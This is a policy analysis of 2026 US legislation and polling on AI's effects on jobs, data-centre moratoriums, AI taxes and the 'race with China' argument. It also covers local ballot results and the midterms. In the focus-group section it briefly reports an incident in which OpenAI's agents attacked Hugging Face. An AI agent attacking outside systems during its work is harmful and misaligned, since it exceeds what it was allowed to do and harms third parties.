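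Suppose a company lays off 40 people because AI now does their work, leaves another 100 posts empty when people resign, and hires 30 engineers to run its AI systems. Its report would show a net loss of 110 jobs, while a count of layoffs alone would show only 40. If the company had also planned to create 60 jobs for graduates and dropped the plan because of AI, those jobs would not appear in the report because nobody had ever held them.

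The bill would require employers to report industry codes, but not the ages or occupations of the people affected. Payroll data showed weak hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The employers' figures couldn't confirm or refute that finding unless the Secretary used a power in the bill to ask for more information.

Company reports would also miss freelancers, such as a translator who loses clients to a chatbot. That gap would matter more if work is moving from employees to freelancers. Palagashvili, a labour economist at the Mercatus Center, told a Senate subcommittee that solo self-employment has grown disproportionately since early 2024 in the fields most exposed to AI, though she doesn't claim that AI caused this.

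The hardest problem is attributing layoffs to AI. A retailer that installs an AI ordering system while its sales are falling can't know how many of the workers it lays off would have kept their jobs without the system. Companies may also have reason to misreport the cause. Representative Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, introduced the House version of the bill with Sara Jacobs and James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate. In *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026), his office quotes his complaint that companies use AI "as cover to push workers out". Such companies would exaggerate AI's role, while those that feared bad publicity would play it down. The bill has no penalty for filing a false report or failing to file one.

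The reports could still help track trends. If the same companies applied the same rough definition every quarter, a sudden rise would be a warning even if the level was wrong.

Warner has since proposed the Workforce Transparency Act, which would let AI developers and their business customers volunteer data on the tasks people use AI for. Most of this data would probably come from companies with little to hide. The Labor Department could seek a court order against a company that knowingly misrepresented its data, a remedy the compulsory scheme lacks.

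### Later bills would cost much more

In the second half of 2026, Democrats proposed taxes and benefits on a far larger scale. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Greg Casar of Texas, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Jacobs want major AI companies to pay more as unemployment rises. A company would owe 2 percent of the value of its tokens, the small units of data that models process, or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever was higher. A company with tokens worth $10 billion and AI revenue of $8 billion would owe $240 million. The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5 percent, and the money would create jobs in areas such as construction, child care and elder care.

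This design partly avoids the attribution problem, because nobody has to prove that AI caused a particular layoff. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, so the tax would also go up for reasons unrelated to AI.

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October. According to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), unemployment benefits under the bill could last 52 weeks when the jobless rate reached 8.5 percent, instead of the usual maximum of 26. Gig workers and others outside the unemployment system could get a separate allowance. People who lost their jobs to technological change could get up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrained. Wyden also wants to tax data centres and end some of their tax breaks, which could help pay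 for these benefits.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill in September to create a federal trust fund for workers. *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), his office's announcement, presents it as a way to make the companies that benefit most from AI invest in American workers. Bernie Sanders went much further, proposing a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give shares in those companies to the public.

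These bills had not become law by early December either. Workers also lost out in the broader negotiations over AI safety and state laws. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, the draft Great American AI Act would have affected how employers manage layoffs and how closely the government monitors AI's effects on jobs. The draft's sponsors left workforce policy out of the narrower FRONTIER Act in July.

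Congress came closest to acting on electricity costs. A Senate measure on data centres' energy costs got 57 votes on 30 September, three short of the 60 it needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026). On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to open debate on a wider bill that would make data centres pay for the power and grid upgrades they need. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) lists Kelly and Elizabeth Warren among the opponents. Both want to make AI companies pay more, and the bill would also speed up federal approval of energy projects, so the vote doesn't reliably show which senators want data centres to cover their own costs.

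### What the moratorium bill would stop

Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on 25 March 2026. It would apply to any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and to sites of more than 20 megawatts built with liquid cooling or a dense power supply, including those used for purposes other than AI.

From the day the bill became law, nobody could build or upgrade such a site. Data centres already running could continue, but work on half-finished ones would stop. Because the definition includes equipment such as server racks, replacing old chips with newer ones would probably count as an upgrade. If so, companies could not offset the halt that way.

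The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that:

- require the government to review and approve AI products before their release
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share AI companies' wealth with the public
- ensure that future data centres do not raise consumers' energy bills or harm the environment
- let affected communities approve or reject these data centres, deny them government subsidies, and require them to create union jobs.

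One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions, so they are more of a negotiating position. They are also demanding. Wyden's benefits and the PREPARE Act's data, for example, might help people cope with displacement but would not prevent it.

The bill would also stop companies from escaping the halt by building abroad with American hardware. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The ban would start immediately, before the United States had such laws itself. Few countries, if any, have laws covering everything from product approval to union jobs at data centres, so at first the ban would probably apply to allies as well as China.

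Sanders's office wrote in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the export ban would "stop a global race" to eliminate jobs or build an AI that destroys the planet. The ban would make the race harder for anyone who depends on American chips, but China could keep building AI with Huawei's chips and the American chips it already has.

The Senate bill has been in the Commerce Committee since March with Sanders as its only sponsor, according to LegiScan's *US SB4214*. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's announcement (2026). The Associated Press described the proposal as unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report WRTV published as *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

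### "China First"

Two of the sharpest objections to the AI data center moratorium came from Democrats. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania wrote on X that "a moratorium is China First" and that the country could adopt guardrails "without handing the win on AI to China", Fox News reported. Warner called the moratorium "idiocy" on the day Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill and said it would give China an edge, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared it to "a complete capitulation" to China, according to The Washington Times (2026).

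Asked about China, Sanders said that "in a sane world" American and Chinese leaders would sit down together to keep AI from destroying humanity. He also said the Chinese were worried about the technology and that the two countries should negotiate joint limits. Ocasio-Cortez, asked the same question, said development could continue once companies supplied their own energy and stopped "free riding" on the public. She did not say what China would do during the halt.

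Sanders's reply depends on an agreement that his bill doesn't require, so the United States would stop building even if China agreed to nothing. The bill's findings cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as industry leaders open to slowing down, but both said they would support doing so if other countries did too.

The critics did not mention the export ban in these remarks, though it would slow China too. In the earlier example of a halt, China caught up in just under three years by doubling its compute annually. If losing access to American chips cut that growth to 30 percent a year, catching up would take more than seven years. Nobody knows what the real growth rate would be, and smuggling would raise it. The critics have a stronger argument about market share, because the ban would stop American companies from selling AI hardware to most of the world.

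Delaying a halt until China accepted one, with inspections, would meet the critics' main objection. But it would give Beijing a say over when American communities got relief from higher bills, and much of the legislation addresses harms that would exist even if China had no AI industry.

### The letter from 40 organisations

In April 2026, 40 organisations asked Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI legislation. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, led the effort with three other groups. Its *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists the signatories, including the AFL-CIO, the Service Employees International Union and the Writers Guild of America West. Two groups that campaign for AI safety, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI, also signed. The Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America had joined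 by 7 May.

The signatories argued that employers had for years used automated systems in ways that harm workers, and that AI was making this worse. They wanted federal law to protect workers everywhere while letting states go further, which conflicted with the preemption bills. They praised members of Congress who had proposed better labour data and rules on workplace surveillance and civil rights, and urged House Democrats' new AI commission to rely on colleagues who understood labour issues.

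The letter did not endorse a particular bill or specify what employers should have to do. That probably made it easier for so many groups to agree, but it gave Congress nothing specific to vote on. The letter also didn't mention China. That is reasonable for rules on surveillance or dismissal, which would hardly affect the American lead, but a member of Congress worried about China would have found no answer to that concern.

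### Why do the parties agree on data and training?

The race with China explains much of the public opposition to the moratorium, but much less of the resistance to ordinary rules for employers.

Better statistics and training would not slow American AI companies down. The White House had already proposed a research hub on AI and jobs in its Action Plan, and Banks would write one into law. Some people cite the race as a reason to help workers. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, endorsed Kelly's bill, saying that workers must not be left behind "if we want to win the global AI competition". Her statement appears in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of supporters' statements from Kelly's office.

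The race also affects how Democrats present more ambitious bills. Horsford promised that the Clarity Act "doesn't slow down innovation". In a white paper on Wyden's data-centre tax, Democratic staff at the Senate Finance Committee (2026) wrote that it would not "put at risk" America's position as the global leader in AI. These assurances show that Horsford and the staff expected the objection, but not that it changed the bills' contents, since politicians who propose a tax usually promise that it won't hurt growth.

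Even on the moratorium, concern about China is hard to separate from other interests. Warner represents Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, where Loudoun County alone has 200 data centres. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium would "limit internet capacity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A senator might reject the bill for any of these reasons, or because a halt would put construction workers out of a job.

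Limits on employers faced strong opposition well before Congress worried about an AI race. The PRO Act, which would have made it easier to form unions, passed the House in 2020 and 2021 almost entirely with Democratic votes, but the Senate never voted on it. The opposition had little to do with China and came from a long-running disagreement between the parties about how much power workers should have over employers. A rule on automated dismissals is part of the same disagreement.

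Who pays is also part of the explanation. Taxpayers would fund the PREPARE Act's surveys, and the training credit would benefit employers financially, while limits on surveillance would impose costs on employers in every industry. NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* reports that industry groups have opposed the proposed restrictions and taxes on data centres. But there is little direct evidence of lobbying against particular worker bills, so it is hard to say how much difference lobbying made.

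Some AI executives are open to the idea of paying. According to Osmonbekov, Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Sanders that the public should have a stake in AI companies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would tell Fortune whether it supported the actual proposals.

Uncertainty about jobs gives members of both parties a good reason to start with data. Most of the experts at a 29 July hearing on the PREPARE Act played down the risk of mass unemployment, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Ken Clark, who runs an employment agency in Indianapolis, was more worried that people would lose the early jobs that give them experience. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, which promotes skills-based hiring, feared that companies could automate the demanding tasks that prepare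 people to become managers.

Those doubts are a reason to be careful about spending hundreds of billions of dollars on job losses that may not come. They are a weaker objection to Wyden's longer benefits, which would start only if unemployment rose sharply. They have almost no bearing on whether Congress should limit surveillance and automated dismissals, because employers already use both.

Committee control affects which bills get a hearing. Banks could hold one on his own bill because he chairs the subcommittee on employment. Wyden's bill needs the approval of a Republican-run committee, and the Senate moratorium bill is before a committee chaired by Ted Cruz, who has used the race with China to argue against regulation. But the Clarity Act has also spent 13 months in committee, even though it has a Republican sponsor and would barely reduce the American lead. A Republican chair may dislike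 a new duty on companies whoever proposes it, or may prefer Banks's bill.

Democrats will run the committees from January. Sanders is now the ranking member of the Senate HELP Committee (2025), which handles labour bills, so he could become its chair. He could then hold hearings on rules for surveillance and dismissals, which Republicans did not do, but a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

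## What do voters want, and does the framing change their minds?

Supporters of the race and supporters of worker protections both claim that the public agrees with them. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports "a resounding yes" on whether Americans share the White House's view of AI as a must-win contest. In a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders used a Quinnipiac poll to argue for halting data-centre construction. Both can be right about their figures, because RAND asked about American leadership and Quinnipiac asked about harm, jobs and regulation.

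### Jobs and regulation, without China

Quinnipiac University ran that poll with its schools of computing and business, using live interviewers who called random phone numbers. Sanders quotes the figures correctly but leaves out some of the results for one question. He writes that only 5 percent of Americans think the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47 percent thought these leaders did not represent them, and another 46 percent said they didn't know enough to say.

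CBS News (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked similar questions about jobs and regulation.

| Pollster | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults, 19–23 March 2026 | Whether "the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not" | 74% not enough, 13% enough |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adults, February–March 2026 | Whether the government has done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |
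| Quinnipiac University | Same poll | Whether advances in AI are likely to lead to fewer job opportunities, more, or not much difference | 70% fewer, 7% more, 18% not much difference |
| CBS News | 2,064 adults, 13–15 May 2026 | Whether AI will "increase, decrease, or not have any impact on the number of jobs available" | 65% decrease, 18% increase, 17% no effect |

Most people want more regulation with either wording of the question, but the answers offered affect the results, especially among Republicans. In the Quinnipiac poll, 23 percent of Republicans said the government was doing enough. When Annenberg offered "about the right amount" as an answer, 39 percent of Republicans chose it.

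The share of respondents expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 percent in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll to 70 percent a year later. Yet only 30 percent of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. The youngest adults were the most pessimistic, with 81 percent expecting fewer jobs, which fits the payroll evidence that hiring of young workers has weakened in occupations exposed to AI.

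In May 2026, the AFL-CIO and David Binder Research polled working people. *New Polling*, the federation's press release, reports that more than 90 percent favoured protections for jobs and privacy. It also reports that 94 percent thought workers should know if AI is monitoring them, while only 7 percent of those in work said their employer had told them how or when AI does this. The release gives no sample size or question wording, and the federation put its method in a separate memo.

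The AFL-CIO was testing support for its own programme, and it also found that workers trust unions more than either party to protect them from AI. People tend to support a protection when they aren't told of any downside, and the AFL-CIO's release mentions none. Quinnipiac had no such stake in the results, and 80 percent of the adults it polled would be unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor.

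The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June and included objections in many of its questions. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 78 percent preferred mandatory safety standards and 8 percent preferred no regulation. The question's wording favoured the standards by describing them as a guard against bioweapons and loss of human control. Across eight wordings, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent.

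Only 16 percent of those voters would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress passes a law, and another 20 percent would let them set their own rules indefinitely. So the ten-year moratorium of 2025 was far from what most voters wanted, but many might accept a federal law that replaced state rules with substantial rules of its own.

### What changes when the question mentions a race?

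Americans generally want their country to lead in AI, but the share who say so depends on the other answers a survey offers. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on American technological competitiveness. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) gives more recent figures. American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants to ban advanced chip sales to China, also ran a survey with YouGov.

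| Pollster | Sample | What people rated | Share who thought it important |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2,000 Americans, spring 2025 | US leadership in AI, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 72% gave at least 6 |
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | The US having more advanced AI than other countries | 79% |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, 22–28 June 2026 | The US being "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence" | 77% at least somewhat, 43% extremely or very |
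| American Compass | 1,000 registered voters, 1–5 May 2026 | "Winning the AI race" | 50% at least somewhat, 32% very |

American Compass's result is much lower, probably because it offered another answer: "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress". A quarter of voters chose it. If they had all called winning at least somewhat important instead, the total would have been 75 percent, close to the other three polls. Many Americans may therefore want their country to lead without believing that another country has to lose. (The survey's summary gives 54 percent instead of 50, but its chart and main text agree on 50.)

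Republicans and older people care most about American leadership in AI. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans called it extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. Among people aged 65 and over, 56 percent said so, more than twice the share of adults under 30. Pew found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was, although American companies lead in compute and models.

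American Compass found that 58 percent of voters would ban all sales of AI chips to China. Asked for the most compelling argument, 44 percent of those who wanted a full ban chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian government, and only 17 percent chose the need for the biggest possible lead in a race.

Few polls ask people to choose between leading in AI and having rules for it, and in those that do, respondents mostly favour rules. Gallup asked about the trade-off without naming China, and 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9 percent put speed first. The polling firm Change Research named China when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still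 preferred stricter rules, even if America might lose its lead. On those terms, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. The article gives no percentages, so it can't show how much naming China reduces support for rules.

A 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. The share who wanted policies for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent, while half still preferred limits. Some of those who switched may have given the answer they thought the pollsters wanted, and the poll had no comparison group that was asked twice without the message about China.

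*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of music, film and other creative organisations. Guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the belief that America must lead China in technology. But people can support both, so the poll doesn't show which one they would give up.

### What experiments have tested

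An experiment can show more clearly whether a message affects people's answers. Researchers randomly assign people to groups that receive different messages. Because the groups should otherwise be alike, a large difference in their answers probably comes from the messages.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, ran the best-known experiment on this subject. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

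- A nationalist article said that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- A warning said that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An appeal to common humanity gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if America gave up some of its advantages.

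The nationalist article barely changed people's views on either policy. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, while the appeal to common humanity had little effect. Two articles warned of war but only one changed opinions, and the difference could come from the wording, the person quoted or chance. Americans on average weakly agreed with both policies, and many saw no conflict between them.

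These results don't rule out an effect from race framing. Even the people who read no article had already read about an arms race, so Zhang and Dafoe were comparing messages within that framing, and the nationalist article may have added little. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and it concerned military spending and cooperation rather than safety rules or worker protections.

No randomised experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether mentioning China changes support for AI rules. The closest recent experiments test other messages or policies. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages about AI's environmental effects on 2,142 Americans. Positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies, so framing can change what people want from government. The race argument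 could plausibly change support too, but these results don't show by how much.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries chose between possible AI rules with different features. The experiment did not test the race argument. In the same survey, support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. The Chinese answers are a poor guide to what Beijing would accept in a treaty, but they do not support the idea that only Americans want AI rules.

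Focus groups can suggest how people reason about China, but not how common each reaction is. The research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to conservative and liberal groups in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some conservative men feared nothing would bind China if America regulated itself, and that most of these men supported a binding international agreement. For them, worry about China was a reason to want rules for both countries, a possibility that polls about beating China usually leave out.

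Engagious also found that a real incident persuaded conservatives more than warnings from AI executives did. In the first round, its script quoted Musk, Altman and Amodei, whose warnings convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second, the script described how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and both groups then found catastrophic risks plausible. The firm changed other parts of the script too, so the incident may not explain the whole difference.

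People can also find an argument convincing and still reject its conclusion. In 2025 the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland asked 1,202 adults about rules for AI systems that make important decisions about people's lives. Majorities of 59 to 69 percent found the arguments against the rules convincing, including one that too much caution would hurt innovation. But respondents were even more wary of AI without constraints.

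Testing the race argument directly would be fairly cheap. A pollster could ask 2,000 people whether employers should have to let a person review automated dismissals, after telling a random half of them that opponents say the rule would help China. If support was near 50 percent, a difference of more than about 4.5 points between the halves would be unlikely to arise by chance. Repeating the test with a data-centre moratorium would show whether the argument is more persuasive against measures that really could make America lose its lead.

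### Forty votes against data centres

Voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on 3 November 2026, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding.

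People usually petition for a ballot measure when they already have a project to fight, so the places that held these votes were not a random sample of the country. But opposition extended well beyond those places. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their communities.

Voters rejected data centres mostly for local reasons. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, points to electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had campaigned against for years. A voter who badly wants America to beat China could still vote against a data centre nearby and hope that another town accepts it. Concern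 about China did not outweigh local objections in these places, but the results do not measure what people think of the race.

They don't amount to support for a national moratorium either. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 57 percent preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI rules, but 38 percent preferred a ban when the alternative was a data centre subject to safety standards and job protections.

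### AI money and the Democratic gains

Candidates backed by AI money did badly in close races. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Stan reported that the AI committees' biggest general-election bet lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans they backed. Public First, the network that favours stronger safeguards, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

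That reading is too simple, because White's figures combine AI money with crypto money, and crypto supplied most of the total. Republicans also lost many races that had nothing to do with AI, so if a committee backed Republicans in close contests, most of its candidates would probably have lost regardless of its advertising. Victories in safe seats are no better as evidence, because those candidates would have won without the money.

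Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms and had gained a net 262 state legislative seats by 5 November. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives opposition to data centres some of the credit. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken hard lines against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

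Voters mostly named concerns other than AI. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), which draws on the same survey, describes an electorate tired of Trump. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports that Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent.

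The 1 percent figure may understate AI's influence. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill might tell a pollster that the economy decided their vote. Tom Perriello, a Democrat running for Congress, had planned not to raise AI in the first months of his campaign, but he recalls in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (2026) that voters asked about it at every event in his first week. However, people who attend campaign events follow politics unusually closely, and a candidate may best remember the questions that suit his argument.

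None of these contests cleanly tested the race argument, because nobody assigned it to some districts and withheld it from others. The districts also differed in their candidates, local economies and electricity prices, and the national swing against Republicans affected nearly all of them.

Cygnal's respondents wanted action on AI. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. But AI hadn't decided their votes, so a member of Congress who opposes a popular AI rule may lose few votes over it, while companies subject to the rule have a strong reason to keep lobbying. This could help explain why the Clarity Act, which would make employers report AI layoffs, has stalled.
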